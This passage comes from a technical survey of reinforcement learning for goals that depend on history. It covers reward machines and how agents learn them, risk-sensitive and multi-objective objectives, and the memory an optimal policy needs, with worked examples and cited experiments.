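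In one experiment, a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. Its reward was 1,000 per lap, minus a small penalty for the force it used. Over 20 runs, the agent that updated every memory state averaged about nine laps by the end of training. A hierarchical agent, which learned a separate skill for each move between memory states, averaged about six. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot, whereas the first agent learned to slow down before turning. An agent that used the same underlying learning algorithm without the extra updates was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

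The extra updates help only if the agent, while working on one part of a task, happens to do what another part requires. In a second task, the robot had to run in one direction past a series of markers and was rewarded only at the last one. The hierarchical agent reached the last marker in fewer than 90 steps, while the agent with the extra updates was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

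The updates also take time because the agent makes one for every memory state. When it learned ten crafting tasks together in a grid world, training took 49 minutes instead of 1.3 minutes. In the lap task, which used neural networks and a graphics processor, training with these updates took no longer than ordinary training.

The machine can also guide learning through potential-based shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process, compute the value of each memory state and use its negative as the potential. In one task, the agent must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential is −0.9 before it has the coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at the end. Breaking a decoration immediately therefore brings a reward of 0.9, the same discounted return as wandering forever without coffee at 0.09 per step. Every way of failing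 gets this return, and success still gets more. Shaping sped up Q-learning in the grid worlds but did not help in the environments with continuous states.

### Learning the machine itself

An agent can also try to infer the machine from the rewards it receives. Gaon and Brafman combined reinforcement learning with two older methods for inferring automata. In the first, the agent tests whether particular histories earn the reward by trying to produce them. In the second, it collects histories with and without the reward and merges prefixes that appear equivalent. With the first method, the agent converges to an optimal policy if a finite automaton can describe the rewards and the agent explores enough.

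Which method worked better depended on how easily the agent could reproduce a history. Asking questions worked much better in an environment with one state, where the agent earned a reward for sequences such as choosing the first option four times and then the third. In a five-by-five grid where actions often failed, the agent could rarely reproduce the history it needed. Asking questions made little progress on a task that rewarded picking up fruit only after cleaning all the stains. The merging method got close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent that had the correct automaton from the start. Tasks with several history-dependent rewards were harder because finding one reward led the agent to stop looking for others.

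Later methods look for the smallest machine that fits the agent's experience. The agent starts with a one-state machine and uses it until some history contradicts it. A constraint solver then searches for a machine that fits every contradicting history so far, trying one memory state, then two, and so on. This fails if the rewards are noisy, because the same labels can then bring different rewards. Either no machine fits, or the solver adds memory states to explain the noise.

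In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) let each transition emit a random reward. A machine fits a history if every observed reward is within a known distance of the machine's predicted average. They tested this on collecting ore and selling it at a fluctuating price, and on a farming cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling. In ten runs of each task, their agent learned an optimal policy, while an earlier method for noise-free rewards ran out of time as its machines grew. A simpler method, which repeated each history and averaged the rewards, worked more slowly in the mining task and got stuck in the farming task, where the same history rarely occurred twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

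The method can't handle every kind of noise. If one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1, the agent can't reliably tell them apart, because the wider range contains the narrower one. Their average rewards differ, so confusing them could lead to the wrong policy.

These methods still need a labelling function, which someone usually has to program for each environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces labels with conditions on the environment state, such as "$x$ is between 2 and 3". If the user supplies only the general form of a condition, such as a box with unknown edges, a constraint solver finds the numbers along with the structure of the machine.

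They tested the method on two tasks that required visiting places in a fixed order, each in a grid version and a continuous version of an office. A third task required a car to climb a hill on the right, stop in the valley and then climb a hill on the left. The agent performed optimally in the grids and well, but not optimally, in the continuous environments. A standard deep-learning agent that received the last 100 states as input did worse, although 100 states should have covered the whole task.

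Some of the inferred machines were simpler than the originals. When the user supplied the exact conditions for one of the grid tasks, the agent found a machine with one fewer memory state than the designer's. The designer had added a separate state for "finished", but the run always ended there, so the state made no difference. In the continuous version with unknown edges, one of the inferred boxes was off by at most about 0.002. A run can pass through that gap, so Krug and Neider don't count the machine as equivalent to the original.

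### Machines from descriptions and tasks not seen in training

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) gives a large language model a description of the task and the environment, and the model produces both the labels and the reward machine. A second model, which takes images as well as text, then assigns labels to each image the agent sees. This division of work matters because models of the second kind tend to give later images in a sequence higher scores even when the agent has made no progress. Since the reward machine tracks the order of events, the second model can label each image on its own. The labels can be wrong, so the agent keeps a probability for each memory state instead of committing to one.

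The method achieved higher success rates than existing ways of getting rewards from vision-language models in all three domains tested: grid navigation, manipulation with a robot arm and collecting objects in a three-dimensional world. It can reuse one set of recorded images for many tasks by computing new rewards for each. For agents that learn by acting, calling the vision-language model at every step takes too much computation, so the researchers train a smaller network to imitate its labels.

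Each new machine normally requires new training. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed as an open problem how to train a single policy that could follow reward machines it had never encountered, although some of the same researchers had already trained agents to follow unseen LTL formulas. DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate presented in 2025, uses automata to follow unseen formulas. It translates a new formula into an automaton that reads endless histories and accepts those that take it through certain memory states infinitely often. Each route to acceptance gives a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. During training, a neural network learns to follow many such sequences. Given a new formula, the agent estimates which sequence it is most likely to complete and follows that one, with no further training.

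Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in a grid of letters and in continuous navigation environments, where it satisfied unseen formulas more often and in fewer steps than earlier methods. Some of these formulas described endless tasks, such as visiting two zones again and again. No discounted sum of rewards can express "infinitely often", but a finite automaton can still track which zone the agent should visit next.

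### Where finite machines stop

Reward machines, like the automata in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, can handle only goals whose prefixes fall into finitely many classes. The labels must also contain the information needed to tell those classes apart.

A small change to the coffee task puts it beyond this limit. Suppose the robot must now deliver one cup for every ring of the bell, even if earlier requests are still unfilled. After $k$ rings and no deliveries, the next $k$ cups earn a reward and the one after that doesn't, unless the bell rings again. Each value of $k$ therefore needs its own memory state, so no finite machine is enough if the number of unanswered rings has no limit. A version of LTL in which later events count for less can also require unbounded memory.

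A run of fixed length has only finitely many prefixes, so some finite machine always exists. It may be far too large to use, though, as in the reversal task. Adding a counter or a stack to the machine makes such goals much easier to write. For the coffee robot, the designer could instead stop counting at nine outstanding cups. That machine needs only ten memory states and gives the wrong reward only if more than nine requests are waiting at once.

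## Goals about total reward: targets, risk and several objectives

The coffee robot that must bring one cup for every ring has to keep a count, and many other goals also depend on the past only through a single running number. In the simplest case, the utility is $U(h) = f(G)$, where $G$ is the undiscounted total reward of the history. Two prefixes that end in the same state with the same total always pass the merging test, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The agent therefore never has to remember more than the total, and for some functions $f$ it doesn't need even that.

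### A target of four

Suppose the utility is 1 if the total reward reaches 4 and 0 otherwise. At the last step, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise.

| Earned so far | Chance of success, sure 1 | Chance of success, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

The sure option is better when the agent has already earned 3, but only the gamble can reach the target when it has earned 1, even though the environment state is the same. An agent that maximises expected reward gambles in both cases, because the gamble has the higher average reward, 1.2.

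Now suppose the agent is equally likely to arrive with a total of 1 or 3. An agent that remembers the total succeeds with probability $\tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac12(1) = 0.7$. An agent that doesn't remember it and gambles with probability $q$ succeeds with probability $0.5 - 0.1q$, which is at most $0.5$.

The last choice needs only two memory states, "exactly 3" and "anything else". Earlier choices may need more, but if all rewards are non-negative whole numbers, five states are always enough, because every total of 4 or more has the same utility.

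### When the agent can forget the total

If the agent has earned $c$ and goes on to earn $x$, its utility is $f(c+x)$. For the agent to forget $c$, the merging test requires

$$f(c+x) = a + b\,f(x), \qquad b > 0,$$

for every $x$, where $a$ and $b$ may depend on $c$. If $f$ is smooth, this means that moving a distance $c$ along the curve always multiplies its slope by the same factor, wherever one starts. A slope that never changes gives a straight line, and a slope that grows or shrinks by a constant factor gives an exponential. No other smooth curve fits.

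When the utility function is exponential, past reward factors out. For example, $f(x) = -2^{-x}$ describes a cautious agent, since each further unit of reward is worth half as much as the one before. If $c$ is the reward already earned and $x$ is the reward still to come, then $f(c+x) = 2^{-c} f(x)$. At the last step of the target example, this agent values the sure option at $-0.5$ and the gamble at $-(0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot \tfrac18) = -0.65$. If it has already earned 3, both values shrink to an eighth and the sure option is still better. Past reward scales both values by the same factor, like the doubled stakes in the doubling game.

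Economists usually convert exponential utility back into units of reward, as $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda G}]$. This is the sure total that the agent would find exactly as good as its gamble. A negative $\lambda$ describes an agent that avoids risk and a positive one an agent that seeks it, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary expected total. The agent above has $\lambda = -\log 2$, and the gamble is worth a sure 0.62 to it. The best value from state $s$ at step $t$ satisfies a version of the Bellman equation that doesn't mention past reward:

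$$V_t(s) = \max_a \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\lambda [R(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')]}.$$

Equations like this one are the basis of dynamic programming, which finds a best policy by working backwards from the last step. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that on finite runs without discounting, linear and exponential utilities are essentially the only objectives that dynamic programming on the original state can optimise exactly in every environment. Their theorem covers every continuous way of scoring the distribution of total reward, where continuous means that a small change in the distribution changes the score only slightly. It holds even for a planner that keeps the full probability distribution of future reward for each state. That distribution leaves out the reward already earned, which an agent with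 a target also needs to track.

The probability of reaching a target is not continuous, because a total just below 4 counts as a miss. Marthe and colleagues rule it out without assuming continuity, using the more basic requirement that adding the same past reward to two options must never reverse their order. The target violates this requirement because the order of the gamble and the sure option reverses when the reward already earned rises from 1 to 3.

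If rewards are discounted, an agent with exponential utility still doesn't need to remember its total reward so far, but it does need to know the step number. After $t$ steps, future reward counts for only $\gamma^t$ as much, so the agent behaves as if $\lambda$ had shrunk to $\lambda\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its aversion to risk falls to about 12% of its original strength after 20 steps.

### The average of the worst outcomes

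Someone who runs a hospital or a pension fund may care most about bad outcomes. A common measure of these is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average total reward over the worst fraction $\tau$ of runs, such as the worst tenth when $\tau = 0.1$.

CVaR is harder to plan for than a target because it isn't the expected value of any utility. The following example is adapted from *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025). The agent gets a total reward of 2 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and an even chance of −1 or 2. With $\tau$ set to one half, a plan to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0 before the toss, since the worst half of runs all end at 0. A plan to gamble is better, with a CVaR of 0.5, because it gives −1 in a quarter of runs and 2 in the rest. But after tails,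 the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0 and the gamble has one of −1, so an agent that recalculates at that point takes the sure 0, even though it was right to plan to gamble.

The agent can avoid this by fixing a threshold $b$ at the start and penalising only the shortfall below it. For any policy,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \max_b \Big( b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big] \Big).$$

Once $b$ is fixed, the quantity in brackets is an ordinary expected utility of the total. In the example, the best threshold is 2. After tails, the sure 0 falls short of it by 2 and the gamble by 1.5 on average, so the agent sticks to its plan. Bäuerle and Ott used this method in 2011. The agent must remember its total, or equivalently how far it still is from $b$, and the designer must search for the best threshold. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that searching a fine enough grid of thresholds gets as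 close to the best CVaR as desired.

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) avoids the need for a record of the total by approximating both CVaR and the probability of missing a target with exponential objectives, which dynamic programming can handle directly. For any positive $\kappa$, $e^{\kappa(T - G)}$ is at least 1 whenever the total $G$ misses the target $T$. Its expected value is therefore an upper bound on the probability of missing, and the planner can make that bound small. However, the resulting policy ignores the total, which can lower its chance of reaching the target. In the coin version of the target example, no policy that ignores the total succeeds more than half the time, while one that remembers it can succeed 70% of the time.

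### Putting the total into the state

To optimise a target exactly, the designer can add the total so far, $g$, to the environment state. On a run of $T$ steps, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V_t(s,g) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}\big(s',\, g + R(s,a,s')\big), \qquad V_T(s,g) = f(g).$$

This works for every utility of the total reward on a run of fixed length. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that a planner tracking the whole distribution of future reward can then also optimise some preferences that no utility can represent, such as accepting a policy only if its total reward is certain not to be negative.

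The size of the enlarged state depends on how many different totals can occur. If every reward is 0, 1, 2 or 3, there are about a trillion possible sequences of rewards over 20 steps but only 61 possible totals, because many sequences have the same sum. This reduction disappears if the reward at step $t$ is either 0 or $2^t$, since every sequence then has a different total. Discounting can have the same effect. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 0 or 1, no two sequences have the same discounted sum, so 20 steps produce 1,048,576 totals.

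The planner can limit the number of possible totals by rounding the total to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ after every step. Each rounding adds an error of at most $\delta/2$, so after $T$ steps the recorded total is off by at most $T\delta/2$. To keep totals between 0 and 100 accurate to within 1 over 100 steps, $\delta$ can be 0.02, which gives 5,001 possible values. The error is harmless if a small change in the total makes only a small change in utility, but it may matter when the goal is to reach a target. For example, if an agent rounds to whole numbers and earns 0.4 on each of ten steps, its recorded total is 0 when the true total is 4.

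Marthe and colleagues bound a related error, which arises in predicting a fixed policy's total future reward. If $N$ equally likely values approximate the distribution of that total at every step, the error is at most proportional to the square of the number of steps divided by $N$. On a 70-step chain with $N = 1{,}000$, the actual error was about half the bound.

For discounted rewards, Ávila Pires and colleagues use a running number called the stock. It starts at minus the target, and after each step the agent adds the reward and divides by $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma = \tfrac12$, a reward of 1 is always available, and the agent wants a discounted total of exactly 0.25. The stock starts at −0.25 and doubles with each step the agent waits. After two steps it is −1, and collecting the reward brings it to zero. Because the stock measures the remaining distance to the target on the same scale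 as the next reward, the agent doesn't also need the step number for utilities such as minus the distance from the target.

On endless runs, a pass-or-fail target can still make dynamic programming fail. Suppose the agent can collect a reward of 1 once, at any step, and its utility is 1 if its discounted total is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Collecting late is as good as collecting early, so a planner may delay forever and get 0, much as in Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the utility changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of total and multiplying all totals by the discount factor $\gamma$ never reverses a preference.

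They also trained a neural network that takes the stock as an input, so the designer can change the target without retraining by changing the starting stock. They tested it on the video game Pong, where each target was a discounted total of points won minus points lost. With a target of 2, the network averaged 1.90. With a target of −4, it averaged −3.97, which it reached by losing points. With a target of 4, it averaged only 2.26, probably because its training data had too few high scores. They had to cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because discounting gave later points too little weight.

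The researchers couldn't reproduce these results without extra training examples, which they generated with a trick similar to the one Toro Icarte and colleagues used for reward machines. The total so far doesn't affect how the ball moves, so one real step can serve as a training example for any stock.

### Paying for the peak

A running number can be a maximum rather than a sum. Some electricity suppliers add a demand charge based on the customer's highest rate of use during busy hours. A home battery can lower the demand charge by supplying power at those times, but how much it should supply depends on the peak so far. Once the house has drawn 3 kilowatts during busy hours, drawing 3 again doesn't raise the demand charge.

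*Extensions of the Dynamic Programming Framework* (Jones and Peet, 2018) gives a small example in which an agent does worse because it forgets the highest level it has reached. The level starts at 0 and can be 0 or 1 after each of three steps. Going up on the first step earns 1, going down on the second earns 1, and going up on the third earns one half. At the end, the agent pays an amount equal to the highest level it reached. The best plan is up, down, up, for a profit of 1.5. But after two steps the level is back at 0, and an agent that has forgotten the earlier peak expects to pay 1 for going up again, so it stays at 0 and finishes with a profit of 1.

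Dynamic programming works again if the agent also tracks one extra number, the peak so far. At each step the agent replaces it with the larger of the old peak and the current level. By comparison, a full record of a day in half-hour steps would contain 96 numbers, the battery's charge and the agent's action at each step. Other goals need slightly more memory. For example, an agent can keep power use steady by minimising the variance of power use over the day, which requires tracking two numbers, the sum so far and the sum of squares so far.

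Jones and Peet tested the method on a simulated home in Arizona with solar panels and a battery, using prices and consumption data from the local utility, Salt River Project. The battery charged when power was cheap and kept enough in reserve to hold the house's demand flat through peak hours. When the day's sunshine was known in advance, the highest demand was 0.70 kilowatts and the monthly cost was \$46.39, about a dollar less than with an earlier method. With random sunshine and a coarser grid, the figures were 1.06 kilowatts and \$47.72.

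Charge, peak and action can all take any value in a range, so the planner has to round all three. Doubling the number of values for each means checking eight times as many combinations per step. In the tests, finer grids generally lowered the bill, though not at every refinement, and they steeply increased computing time.

### Several totals at once

An agent may also have several kinds of reward to balance, such as speed and safety, or benefits to two groups of people. It then has a total for each, $G_1, \ldots, G_d$, and a utility function $u$ that combines them. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the designer can apply the weights to each step's rewards and the agent needs no record. Otherwise, the designer has to choose between two criteria:

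$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(G_1,\ldots,G_d)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad u\big(\mathbb{E}[G_1],\ldots,\mathbb{E}[G_d]\big).$$

The first is the expected utility of the totals, which suits cases where every run should strike a good balance. A clinic that treats each patient once would want this. The second is the utility of the expected totals, which suits cases where only the average over many runs matters. A delivery firm that wants to divide its service fairly between two districts over a year might accept it.

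Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example that is essentially the coin and fruit task. A fair coin gives the agent either $(4,0)$ or $(0,4)$. The agent then chooses one of the same two rewards, and $u$ is the smaller of the two totals. The best expected utility is 4 if the agent has a record of the first reward and 2 if it does not.

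If the utility is instead applied to the expected totals, an agent with no memory can do as well as the agent that remembers by tossing a coin each time to choose between the two rewards. Half its runs then end with either $(8,0)$ or $(0,8)$, but its expected totals are 4 and 4. The same is true in any fully observed process, because for every policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure and so the same expected totals.

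However, the memoryless policy may have to randomise. If the agent in the example must always make the same choice in the same state, its expected totals are 6 and 2, and their utility is 2. Recording the first reward raises the utility back to 4, because that reward is random and the agent's choice can depend on it. Vamplew and Foale note that the second criterion can also require a record, though the need is clearest for the first.

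Sometimes the agent can work out the reward totals from the environment state alone. This happens if the environment is deterministic, or if the agent receives rewards only on the step that ends the run. In other cases, the agent must keep observing or estimating its rewards after training to update the totals.

Each added objective multiplies the number of possible records, so three objectives with 61 possible totals each allow up to 226,981 combinations. A neural network needs only three inputs to represent these totals, but it also has to predict several kinds of future reward accurately enough to trade them off. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained their agent to leave a small grid as fast as possible while keeping a second total above a chosen bound. With a bound of zero, the best route takes five steps. With a penalty of 50 per unit of shortfall, the agent took 5.9 steps on average. With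 a penalty of 500, it took 12.1 because it first collected extra reward that it didn't need. The best route was the same in both cases, but the heavier penalty magnified any small error in the agent's forecast of the shortfall.

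## Goals whose optimal policy needs unbounded memory

On an endless run, a goal expressed by a short formula can have an optimal policy that counts without limit, even in an environment with only three states. Finite memory is enough for every goal on a run of fixed length, and an agent with a target for its total reward can stop counting once it reaches the target.

Ordinary LTL goals never need unbounded memory if the environment is finite. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that there is always a finite-memory policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The agent can track a suitable finite automaton alongside the environment. Whether the run satisfies the formula then depends on which pairs of environment state and automaton state keep recurring. There are finitely many pairs, so the agent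 only has to reach a good set of them and keep circulating there. A memoryless policy over the pairs can do that.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that discounted rewards can lead an agent to such a policy if the designer chooses suitable rewards and discount factors for the product process. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that no discounted sum equals the utility "$p$ happens infinitely often", because here the rewards only need to yield the right optimal policy in one environment. But Alur and colleagues note that reductions of this kind use parameters that depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know.

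### A wait the agent must remember

Discounted LTL gives each history a value between 0 and 1 that depends on timing, whereas in ordinary LTL, "eventually $p$" is equally true whether $p$ happens at step 5 or step 5,000. $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\, p$ ("eventually $p$") is worth $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first becomes true after $n$ steps, and $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\, p$ ("always $p$") is worth $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first becomes false after $n$ steps. The value of "A and B" is the smaller of the values of A and B. Each operator can have its own discount factor $\lambda$, which is enough to make an optimal policy need unbounded memory.

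The proof by Alur and colleagues uses three states, which we can picture as a robot waiting for a charger, charging, and working. The wait ends with a fixed probability at each step, so its length $k_0$ is random. The robot then charges for as many steps $k_1$ as it likes and afterwards works forever. It should charge early and for a long time, but also start work soon:

$$\mathsf{F}_{0.9}\,\mathsf{G}_{0.99}\,\mathit{charging} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}_{0.99}\,\mathit{working}.$$

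The utility of a run that reaches the last state is therefore

$$\min\big(0.9^{k_0}(1-0.99^{k_1}),\; 0.99^{k_0+k_1}\big).$$

Charging for longer raises the first number and lowers the second, so the best $k_1$ is within one step of the point where they are equal. Dividing both by $0.9^{k_0}$ gives $1-0.99^{k_1} = 1.1^{k_0}\cdot 0.99^{k_1}$ at that point, and so

$$k_1 = \frac{\log(1+1.1^{k_0})}{\log(1/0.99)}.$$

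| Steps waited | Best number of steps to charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 127 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 475 | 0.005 |

Each step of waiting reduces the score for charging by 10% but the score for starting work by only 1%. After a long wait, the charging score limits the utility, so the robot should accept more delay to raise it. Each extra step of waiting adds about 5 to 9.5 steps to the best charging time.

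Now suppose the robot has a thousand memory states. Among any 1,001 possible waits, at least two leave it in the same memory state when charging begins. It then charges for the same time after both, or draws the time from the same distribution, although the best times differ. Every wait has a positive probability, so this puts its expected utility below the optimum. The same argument works for any finite number of memory states, so the robot needs a counter with no upper limit.

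### One discount factor, or a small error

If both discount factors are 0.99, the two scores become $0.99^{k_0}(1-0.99^{k_1})$ and $0.99^{k_0}\cdot 0.99^{k_1}$. Waiting $k_0$ steps multiplies both scores by $0.99^{k_0}$, just as doubling the stakes scaled both scores in the earlier game, so prefixes with different waits pass the merging test. The robot should charge for 69 steps however long it waited.

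Alur and colleagues prove that this works for every formula whose operators all share one discount factor $\lambda$. They build a finite reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every history. The value of "A or B" is the larger of the values of A and B, so its machine runs the machines for A and B in parallel and records the lead of one over the other, divided by the most that future rewards can still add. Once the lead reaches 1, it is final, and the machine that is behind can be dropped. While both earn the same rewards, the lead grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$ at every step, because discounting reduces what the future can add. At $\lambda = 0.99$, a lead of 0.01 becomes final after 459 steps. Only finitely many leads can occur before one becomes final, so the combined machine is finite.

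The memory required may still be large. With a single discount factor $\lambda$, the best charging time is about $\log 0.5/\log\lambda$ steps, which is 7 at $\lambda = 0.9$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The robot needs a timer to count these steps, and the number it must count grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

A designer who wants to keep different discount factors can settle for a near-optimal policy. Discounted LTL utilities are continuous: if two histories have the same labels for $T$ steps, their values differ by at most about $\lambda_{\max}^T$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest discount factor in the formula. To keep the difference below $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

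$$T \ge \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log \lambda_{\max}}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda_{\max} = 0.99$, this is 459 steps. Alur and colleagues treat the run as if it ended there, add the sequence of labels so far to the state, and give the value of that sequence as a final reward. Any standard algorithm for runs of fixed length can then find a near-optimal policy.

This proves that finite memory is enough, but the table is too large to build. Two true-or-false labels give four possibilities per step, so there are $4^{459}$, or about $10^{276}$, possible sequences. As in the reversal task, the record is short, at 918 bits, but the table needs a row for every possible sequence.

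The charging robot needs far less memory. It always waits, then charges, then works, so only about 100,000 sequences of that length can occur, and most of them can share a memory state with others. After a wait of 44 steps, the utility is below 0.01 whatever the robot does, so it can stop counting there. The longest charge it then has to time is 419 steps, and it can reuse the memory states it used to count the wait. About 420 memory states are therefore enough to keep the loss below 0.01.

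Without continuity, finite memory can fall short by a fixed amount. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) studies agents that try to make their discounted rewards add up to an exact target. It gives a finite process in which an optimal policy exists but has a strictly higher chance of success than the best finite-memory policy. If an optimal policy exists for a problem of this kind, either no finite memory is enough, or a number of memory states polynomial in the numbers defining the problem (though not in how many digits they have) is enough. That many states are always enough for an agent that instead tries to make the exact total as unlikely as possible.

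### Long-run averages

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it works and 0 for every step it charges. Its utility is its long-run average reward if it charges infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Charging on every hundredth step gives a utility of 0.99. A finite-memory policy that charges infinitely often spends some fixed, positive share of its steps charging in the long run, so its average stays below 1. A robot that charges at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has charged only 20 times after a million steps, and its average tends to exactly 1, but it needs unbounded memory to time the ever-longer gaps between charges.

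In a finite process, maximizing the long-run average alone doesn't require unbounded memory. Without the charging requirement, the robot would always work. In *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, Mayr and Munday (2022) cite the general result that every finite process has a deterministic memoryless policy that gives the best long-run average, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. They prove that such a policy may not exist when the process has countably infinitely many states, meaning infinitely many that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such processes describe systems with queues or stacks of unlimited size.

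In the main example, the agent plays infinitely many rounds and wants a long-run average reward of at least 0. In round $n$, it receives $i$ times a stake $m_n$, where $i$ is drawn at random. It then chooses a number $j$ and pays back $j$ times the stake. Every choice except the highest carries a small risk of a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step, and lower numbers are riskier. The stake outweighs everything from earlier rounds, so an agent that pays back more than it received lowers its average below −1. An agent that pays back less takes an unnecessary risk of the trap. The agent should therefore always choose $j = i$, which requires remembering $i$.

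The range of possible numbers grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so an agent with a fixed number of memory states will, from some round on, confuse two numbers in every round. Mayr and Munday choose the probabilities so that the resulting risks of failure add up to infinity, which makes failure certain. If the agent always matches the number, the risks have a finite sum, and it can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes by skipping enough early rounds. Here, unlike in discounted LTL, even a near-optimal policy needs unbounded memory.

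The state in this example reveals the step number, so counting steps doesn't help. Keeping a total of all rewards helps, because the agent can tell from it which number was drawn at random. In a second version, the state reveals the total instead, and the agent has to count steps. Mayr and Munday prove that the step count and the reward total together are always enough. They also study goals about the latest reward and about the total so far. In each case, the agent maximises the probability that, for every negative number, the quantity eventually stays above it.

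| Quantity | Memory needed if every state has finitely many successors | Memory needed if a state can have infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reward | None | Step counter |
| Total so far | Reward counter | Both counters |
| Average so far | Both counters | Both counters |

A long-run average can require a record of the past even though no finite prefix affects it. It isn't continuous, so the merging test puts no limit on the memory an agent needs, as with the goal of picking both fruits infinitely often. Memory stays low in a finite process because the agent keeps returning to the same states and the same stakes, and it can do no better than repeat the best cycle it can reach. In the example with rounds, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and each round can undo all the earlier ones. The need for memory doesn't depend on very large rewards, since Mayr and Munday obtain the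 same lower bounds with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and at most two successors per state.

### Learning that never stops

An agent in a finite process may still need unbounded memory if it doesn't know the transition probabilities. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies agents that learn to maximise their long-run average reward during a single endless run. The agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities, but has to discover the probabilities and rewards. In the simplest case, it can get from any state to any other.

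With finite memory, the agent can explore for a fixed time, estimate the probabilities, and from then on follow the policy that looks best. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, a long enough exploration phase brings the average within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with probability at least $1-\gamma$. No finite-memory policy can guarantee more in every such process, because the sample may be misleading and the agent can't keep refining its estimates forever.

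An agent with unbounded memory can alternate between exploring and using what it has learned. The exploration phases get longer, so its estimates keep improving. The phases in which it uses those estimates grow fast enough that the share of time spent exploring approaches zero. Křetínský and colleagues prove that the agent then gets the best possible average reward with probability 1.

They obtain the same improvement when the agent must also satisfy a temporal constraint with probability 1. The constraint is a parity condition, a standard form into which any LTL formula can be translated. Each state has a number, and the smallest number that recurs forever must be even. In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. Action $b$ may give more reward, but only $a$ can lead to a state that the agent has to keep visiting. If a finite-memory agent finds that $b$ gives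 more reward, it can choose $b$ many times, then $a$ once, and repeat, but it loses a little reward in every round. An agent with unbounded memory can satisfy the constraint and lose nothing in the long run.

This works if the agent satisfies the constraint by visiting all the states again and again. In another example, two acceptable regions lie on either side of a state that the agent may visit only finitely often. The agent must eventually commit to one region, perhaps the wrong one, and can then learn nothing more about the other. Unbounded memory gives no better guarantee than finite memory in this case. A stricter constraint also weakens the guarantee. If every run must satisfy the parity condition, including runs with probability zero, the agent has to permanently give up the action with the higher reward after a long enough streak of bad luck. It can then make the best average reward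 very likely, but not certain.

### What finite samples can guarantee

A goal that needs little memory can still be impossible to learn reliably. The usual standard for reliable learning is called probably approximately correct (PAC). For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the algorithm must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

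Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an algorithm can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "$p$ holds for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually $p$" and "always $p$" do not.

The argument for the objective "eventually reach the goal" uses two environments, each with a start, a goal and a dead end. In the first, action 1 leads from the start to the goal with probability $p$, and action 2 leads from the start to the dead end with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays at the start. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. The best policy is to always choose action 1 in the first environment and action 2 in the second, which requires no memory if the agent knows which environment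 it is in.

Until the agent has seen at least one exit from the start, it can't tell the environments apart. Whatever it does, its policy will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$, so its chance of failure in that environment is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

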